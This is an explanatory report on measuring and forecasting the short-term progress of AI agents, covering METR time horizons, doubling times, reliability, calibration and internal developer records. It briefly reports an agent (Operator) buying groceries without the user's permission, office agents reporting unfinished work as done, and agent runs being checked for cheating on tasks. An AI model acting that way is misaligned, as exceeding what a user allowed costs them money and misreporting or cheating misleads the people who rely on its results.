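# How fast AI agents improve over six months, and how well people judge it

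## What is being judged: capability, reliability and pace

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or code. Developers release better agents every few months, and the public often first sees a new one in a demonstration, a selected example of the agent at work, shown live or on video by its maker or a user. Viewers tend to form one belief about whether the agent would do the same job for them, and another about what later agents will be able to do in six months or a year. Either belief can turn out to be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

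OpenAI released an agent called Operator on January 23, 2025. Information Age reported that in the launch demonstrations it navigated web pages to reserve restaurant tables, buy clothes and order food. OpenAI wrote that users had only to describe a task and Operator "can handle the rest". Suppose two people, Ruth and Daniel, watched the same video of these demonstrations.

Ruth bought the $200 subscription to hand her errands over to Operator, but she expected too much of it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the research post published at launch, reports ten attempts at each of several errands. Operator built a Spotify playlist all ten times but found a suitable Seattle townhouse only three times. In a Washington Post account, also run by the NZ Herald, a reporter used Operator for a week and got a restaurant booking. But when the reporter asked it to find the cheapest eggs for delivery,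 it bought a dozen without permission, for $31 including fees.

Daniel looked up the test scores. On OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a whole computer, Operator's model succeeded on 38.1% of tasks and people on 72.4%. He concluded that agents were many years away from using a computer as well as a person does. Fifteen months later, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reported that modern agents solve more OSWorld tasks than the human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a successor, includes a demonstration of apartment hunting, which is close to the errand that Operator failed seven times in ten. The demonstration does not show how often Astra succeeds.

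### Capability, reliability and usefulness

OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. They are usually most interested in frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date. The question of whether an agent "can do" a job, which a benchmark score seems to answer, combines three quantities. Capability is the best a system can do. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the same kind of task under ordinary conditions. Usefulness at work is the benefit that remains after subtracting the effort people spend explaining the job, checking the result and fixing mistakes.

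The gap between capability and reliability can be wide. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran Agent S3, a strong agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 model, ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times. On the roughly 42% that it solved in some runs but not others, whether a viewer sees a success or a failure in a single run is largely luck. A viewer who sees a success will probably overrate the agent's reliability. If the same viewer then sees it fail another of these tasks, they may conclude that the task is beyond the agent and so underrate its capability.

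An average score also doesn't show whether an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. In a separate comparison with three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded on 57.6% of single runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would succeed on all three runs for about 19% of tasks (0.576 cubed). It actually did so for 45.4%, which suggests that it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly never on others. Someone with one recurring job can therefore learn more from a few trials on that job than from the agent's average score.

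An agent's reliability also depends on how the prompt is worded. In OpenAI's trials of Operator, a search for a London concert hall succeeded eight times in ten when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed to the site's filters, and three times in ten without those hints. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They took the clarifications from the scoring scripts, which ordinary users do not have, so careful prompting probably helps those users less. Still, a demonstrator who has found wording that works will get more reliable results than a newcomer. Judging the agent by that demonstration introduces a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people see cases picked for how they turned out.

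In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months and found only small overall improvements in reliability, despite large gains in accuracy. Their overall reliability score averages consistency across runs, robustness to faults and rewording, and predictability, meaning whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results; they score safety separately. For a task on which an agent succeeds with frequency *p*, their measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three runs of five has become more capable, but its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04. The small improvement in reliability is therefore compatible with agents failing less often than they did two years ago, but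 it means users still have trouble knowing when they will fail.

That trouble is a large part of why usefulness lags. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, because nobody catches an autonomous system's mistakes before they have consequences. Some of this problem remains even at very high scores. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The agents lose most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and they usually report the work as done anyway, so an employer who cares about the last 2% has to check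 all of it.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch computes from many benchmarks. One research group's work is a narrow sample, but the result suggests that a model can top a capability ranking and still not be ready for a job.

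### Time horizons and doubling times

To judge pace, researchers need a scale that is not capped at 100%. The most influential is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or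 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. The horizon applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and clearly scored, not to everything a person can do in two hours. METR's human times correspond to a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who lacks the background knowledge of someone long in the job. The 50% success rate is an average over uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

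The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%. If the curve kept the same shape further out, the model would reach 99% success only on tasks of about a minute and a half. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, so this last number only illustrates how sharply the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises.

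The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity, here the horizon, becomes twice as large. Over six months, with a doubling time of *d* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power 6/*d*. The original paper put *d* at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and some later estimates for recent models are shorter. The differences look small when people state them in months, and larger when they work them through:

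| Doubling time | Growth in six months | A 5-hour horizon becomes | Success on a task that began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 9.1 hours | 63% |
| 4.3 months | 2.6-fold | 13.2 hours | 70% |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 15.9 hours | 73% |

The last column assumes that the success curve shifts toward longer tasks but keeps its shape, including the fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The column helps explain how two honest observers can disagree about the pace. Someone who follows the chart sees the horizon triple in half a year, while someone who gives the agent the same job every week sees its success rate rise from half to about three-quarters, a much less dramatic improvement.

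A single six-month window is also a poor basis for estimating *d*. The fastest and slowest rows of the table differ by a factor of less than 1.8, while METR's (2026) upper confidence bound for one leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times its central estimate. Two measurements this noisy, taken six months apart, are hardly enough to distinguish those rows. Longer series give better estimates, partly because some errors cancel. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

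Some tasks also have no growth rate yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI already does to some minimal standard, but makes forecasters expect too little progress on tasks it cannot do at all. A 2016 table of AI's abilities, which Erdil reproduces, has no entry for programming or mathematics. Erdil is mainly concerned with forecasts several years ahead. Daniel's mistake was simpler, because AI could already do some OSWorld tasks and had a growth rate to extrapolate. One model had scored 38.1%, and the model it displaced had scored 22%.

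### What counts as good judgment

Being wrong once proves little about a forecaster. Researchers who score predictions look at many of them and ask about separate properties.

Bias is the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low on average. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores of 60, 70, 50 and 80 on four benchmarks, and the models reach 70, 75, 65 and 80. The errors are −10, −5, −15 and 0, so the forecasts are 7.5 points too low on average. Forecasts can have zero bias and still be inaccurate, because errors of +20 and −20 average to zero. For quantities that grow by multiplication, ratios are a fairer measure of error. If a forecaster predicts a time horizon of 8 hours and it reaches 16, the forecast is too low by a factor of two.

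Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that come true. If someone makes 20 predictions at 80% confidence, about 16 should come true. If only 12 do, the forecaster is overconfident. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. A person who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if half the answers are yes, but those forecasts don't show which answers are more likely to be yes.

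Interval coverage applies the same idea to ranges. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts of the form "I am 90% sure that the horizon in June will be between 10 and 20 hours", about nine of the ranges should contain the outcome. If only six do, the ranges are too narrow, and if the four outcomes that missed were all above their ranges, the forecaster is also biased low. A forecaster can get perfect coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges, so the width of the ranges matters too.

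On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed that the longest would exceed 100 hours by December. However, the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR later warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Even a well-calibrated range from the 20th to the 80th percentile should miss four times in ten, so one miss is weak evidence about calibration, though the "again" in the title suggests that Cotra may tend to underestimate.

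Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the problem. Benchmark series can establish pace, at least on tasks with clear scoring. Records of real use show whether the gains carry over to ordinary work. The gap may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts benchmark-based horizons at more than 30 times those seen in work inside OpenAI and Google. Case histories can prove that a particular demonstration misled people, but not how often this happens, because people write up the notorious cases. Controlled experiments can isolate what causes a mistaken inference, though these usually use simple tasks and paid participants. Scored forecasts measure bias and coverage directly, but only for the people who chose to forecast. Repeated surveys can track how expectations change from one half-year to the next, though they seldom show why.

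## Benchmark measurements of progress over short windows

When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, it estimated that they were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, its estimate was 3.6 months. Agents probably did start to improve faster in between, but METR also changed its tasks, and some of the newer estimates leave out the slower early years. Over six months, choices like these can affect measured improvement as much as actual progress does.

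### From raw results to a time horizon

The task suite behind METR's figures for early 2026 contains 228 tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) divides them into 66 very short tasks, 157 longer ones and five machine-learning research problems. To average people's successful times on a task, METR uses the geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 3.3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically make about four attempts at a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's figure instead.

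METR tunes each agent's set-up on practice tasks before the real runs. Afterwards, reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them if necessary. The logistic curve that METR fits to the results gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* equals one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at five hours and β at 0.86, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a five-hour task and 20% on a 25-hour task. METR chooses the *h* and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts and refits the curve each time.

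Two numbers cannot describe every pattern of success. METR (2026) points out in a January note on the method's limitations that the 80% horizon is not measured fully separately from the 50% horizon. An agent that improves only on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has not become worse at any task. A six-month change in the 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence of a change in reliability on short tasks.

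### Changing the tasks, changing the trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the original suite of 170 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had little effect on the results. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, so the longest trend still uses old figures for models from before 2023.

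| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in six months, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9-fold, 1.9-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.2-fold, 2.6-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.2-fold, 4.2-fold |

Dropping the early years (reading down a column) changes the trend more than changing the tasks does. Growth looks faster when only more recent models are included, which fits a real acceleration, but the later trends are based on fewer models. The since-2023 figure on the new tasks has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, and METR gave no interval for the since-2024 figure.

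The new tasks also made the trend steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of some older models and raising those of some newer ones, though the models had not changed. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks that would have prevented this.

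The 3.6-month doubling time comes from METR's next revision, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, including tests of judgment on which the models did poorly. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is between January's two figures for recent years, 131 and 89 days. It therefore does not show that growth sped up again during 2026, but it does make a return to the seven-month pace look unlikely.

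### One window, worked through

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a little over seven months later. On the new tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 121 minutes for o3 (95% confidence interval 74 to 201) and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). The estimate grew 2.6-fold, or 1.4 doublings, so one doubling took about five months.

The ends of the intervals lead to very different conclusions. If o3's true horizon was 201 minutes and Opus 4.5's was 170, there was no gain. If the true values were 74 and 729, the horizon grew almost tenfold, doubling about every two months.

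That range is too wide, because its ends require both estimates to be off by the full extent of their intervals, in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent, a rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 1.1-fold to 6.4-fold. But the errors are partly shared, because both models took the same tasks and METR compared both with the same human times. If the suite contains many tasks that suit AI, for example, both horizons come out too long and the ratio between them changes less. The range for growth is therefore probably narrower still, though the published intervals don't show by how much.

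The best estimate also depends on the task suite. On the old tasks, the horizon grew 3.1-fold, from 94 minutes for o3 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5. So the new tasks made progress look slower over this window, although they made it look faster over the whole period since 2023.

Other pairs of releases give even more varied rates of improvement. On February 20, 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from about five hours to about 12. That implies a doubling time of two months. The OpenAI release implies no progress, since GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 390 minutes and, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, its predecessor GPT-5.2 had scored 394.

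The newsletter also fitted a trend to the previous six months alone and got a doubling time of 45.5 days, which means a horizon grows 16-fold in half a year. METR's own figure for the period since 2023, updated with the same new models, was 122.6 days. One striking release had far more influence on the slope of the six-month fit than on the slope of the longer one.

Release dates also distort short-window measurements, because the frontier moves in jumps. In early August 2025, GPT-5 had the longest horizon in the new series, at 214 minutes. By the end of January 2026, GPT-5.2 had the longest, at 394 minutes, a 1.8-fold increase in six months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, and moving the window two weeks later to include it raises the increase to more than threefold, without any change in the underlying pace of research. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record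 of the most capable models, since it skips some releases and needs at least one or two weeks to test each of the others, so a flat stretch on the chart can mean that the newest model hasn't been measured yet.

### Near the top of the scale

Estimates also become unstable when a model approaches the limit of the suite, as happened with Opus 4.6. METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval that, according to the newsletter Natural 20, stretched up to 98 hours. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting and lowered the estimate to just under 12 hours.

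The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularization, which statisticians use to keep a fit from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve too shallow. A shallower curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so for a strong model it reaches 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the estimated horizon. The error therefore inflated both the latest horizon and the apparent growth from weak to strong models.

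METR also tried other reasonable choices, including leaving out the publicly available tasks, which are about 15% of the suite. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons move by only 5% to 10%. The five machine-learning research problems account for most of Opus 4.6's drop. It succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

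In another test, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length. For a model this close to the top of the suite, the 50% horizon therefore depends partly on how the curve handles failures on very easy tasks.

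The human times are also less certain for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It estimates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high. If researchers estimate the lengths of many ten-hour tasks, they will label some of them as 20-hour tasks, and an agent that completes those gets credit for 20 hours. METR's tentative correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% with the standard curve. For the leading models, METR could not rule out reductions anywhere from zero to 60%.

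These variations mostly stay inside the published confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which was very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics. The suite has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the suite provides very little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

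METR reached that point on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The series on that suite ended there, and the next revision came in November. The best-known chart of agents' progress therefore had no new points for half a year, even though several stronger models appeared in that time. The gap is not evidence of a plateau, and a line joining the May and November figures would be misleading because the tasks differ.

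### Why growth rates hold up better than horizons

The doubts about absolute horizons apply less to the growth rate. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10% but had much larger effects on the horizons. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the times of people who finished, which makes tasks look shorter than they are, because those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. This correction pushes in the opposite direction to METR's correction for overestimated long tasks, so the horizons could be too high or too low overall. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

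The measured growth rate holds only if the error is about the same at every task length. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger experts, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. Those experts would finish faster than typical professionals, so the measured lengths of long tasks would be too short, while those of short tasks would be unaffected. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, older models' would be about right, and the true growth would be faster than measured. To settle this, METR would have to release more data about who attempted which task.

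*WeirdML Time Horizons* offers a partial check on METR's results by applying METR's approach to different tasks, 17 unusual machine-learning problems. It finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8, for leading models from June 2023 to February 2026. The best model's horizon grew about 2.7-fold, from 8.4 hours for o4-mini in April 2025 to 22.3 hours for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. This is almost the same as the growth METR measured between o3 and Opus 4.5 over the same months.

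The absolute horizons differ widely. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of nearly 38 hours on WeirdML, three times METR's figure. Nobody timed people on the WeirdML tasks, so the horizons rely on four AI models' guesses of how long a researcher would need. The benchmark creator's own guesses for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower. Rescaling all the times to match the creator's guesses gave horizons close to METR's and raised the doubling time only to 5.7 months. The agreement about pace is encouraging, but it is a loose check because it relies on 17 tasks and guessed times.

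The same proportional growth in the horizon may not represent the same improvement at every length. Horizon estimates usually assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons with a flexible curve instead, and found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. An agent that goes from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

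Frontier models passed through that easy stretch between GPT-4 (a horizon of about four minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour, in early 2025). Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include that stretch, so they probably overstate how fast the underlying ability grew in those years. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. The windows since mid-2025 cover only horizons above 30 minutes, where doublings are more comparable with one another.

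*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four match past results about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. The differences should matter less over the next six months than over several years, though the data alone don't show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking.

The measured rate of progress also depends on how researchers define the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. On METR's data, this horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Both people and AI models fail more often as tasks get longer, so this horizon is the point where two falling reliability curves cross. When the curves are close together, a small improvement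 in the AI model can move the crossing a long way. The faster figure is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating when AI will match people's reliability, but a poor guide to how much more an agent will do in six months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the pace at Anthropic

The ECI avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on one suite of tasks or on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI explains that a single benchmark can't distinguish very weak models from one another, or very strong ones. The index addresses this by linking benchmarks. When several models have been run on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results show how far apart the two are in difficulty. Epoch can then use one scale to compare an old model run only on the easy benchmark with a new model run only on the hard one. The drawback is that a point on this scale, unlike an hour of human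 work, has no everyday meaning.

Progress on the ECI also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, but its agreement with METR's series is less independent than it looks. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. It found none on a version of WeirdML that gives models no outside tools. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. That is too little data for a strong test. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

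Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, which includes models it has not released. METR used AECI in an investigation between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when its staff worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, six months at Anthropic now bring as much progress as a year did before. The equivalent is about eight months at 1.3 times the rate and a year and a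 half at 3 times.

The AECI scores give a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing them give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the factor drops to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the gains more meaningful.

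A single large jump can also look like faster growth, especially within one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after. The internal models make that explanation hard to sustain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos also fits well if the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. Even on this more cautious reading, Anthropic's progress has sped up, but a forecaster who treats the jump as part of the normal pace will overestimate progress over the next six months.

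Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour must be the square of the speedup in methods, which is four to nine times.

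Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12 times. The two numbers are consistent, but the first comes from a very simple model and the second from self-reports, so the match adds only modest support.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It also wrote that much of this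 material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

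## How benchmark gains compare with results in real work

Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a fixed scoring rule. Much ordinary work has neither, so agents could improve quickly on benchmarks without becoming much more useful in real work. Testing this requires records of real work, which developers rarely publish. One exception is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026), a report on how coding agents are changing its own AI research.

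### OpenAI's record of its own agents

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The estimate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is a big change in seven months for a researcher who hands over such tasks every day, though the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks.

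Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. A researcher who uses agents mainly for monitoring will think much better of them than a colleague who uses them to write serving code, and both may be judging accurately for their own work.

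OpenAI has no answer key for its researchers' requests, so it used AI to judge the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, describes the method. An AI agent classified the tasks, and OpenAI counted only those whose outcome it could establish, sorting them by an estimate of how long a person would need. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, but the September description shows where such numbers can go wrong.

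Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, 20 have unclear outcomes, and 37 of the other 80 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. Tasks that are hard to judge are probably also harder for agents, which would make the reported rate too high.

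The sample also omits work that researchers didn't delegate. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, so 46% is not the share of AI research that agents can do. Researchers also learn what to delegate, and OpenAI cautioned that they may have changed what they assigned. If agents split their work equally between monitoring and serving code, their average at the rates above would be 52%. Raising monitoring to 70% of the work would lift the average to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. If the tasks within each band also became harder, the figures would understate the agents' progress.

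Requiring agents to finish without human intervention is a demanding standard. In the six months before the September post, over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who corrects an agent once and receives most of a day's work has still saved time. Some interventions may also result from vague requests, which are much less likely in METR's self-contained tasks.

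Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of shifting assignments. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only one task, and a script's running time is as easy to score as any benchmark. Still, the result shows that at least some of the gains reach people who work alongside agents.

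OpenAI researchers' behaviour also suggests that agents are becoming more useful. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from about $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, but this is harder to interpret because people can run agents more, or switch to more expensive ones, without getting more done.

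Opinions inside OpenAI are mixed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and self-reports can be wrong. In an earlier METR trial, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment.

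### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the job is 0.99 to the power 100, or 37%. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, that chance rises to 90%. On a five-step job, the same improvement raises the chance from 95% to 99.5%, so someone watching a short demonstration would hardly notice the difference.

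Agents can get the same benefit by correcting their own errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to time horizons in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t* is then

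p = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. Success halves with every additional *h*, like the amount of a radioactive substance, so the agent has a 50% chance at *h* and a 25% chance at twice *h*. It reaches 80% at 0.32 times *h*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons are further apart than Ord's model predicts. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original estimates for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of almost four hours, but METR's estimate was only a little over one. Some of the discrepancy may come from METR's logistic curve, which has a different shape from Ord's.

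OpenAI's figures allow a test of whether agents fail at a constant rate that doesn't depend on fitting METR's curve. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band are roughly twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour band. Under a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so October's 46% on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones. The agents achieved 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the agents achieved 13%. Part of the difference may arise because researchers delegate long tasks only when they expect an agent to cope.

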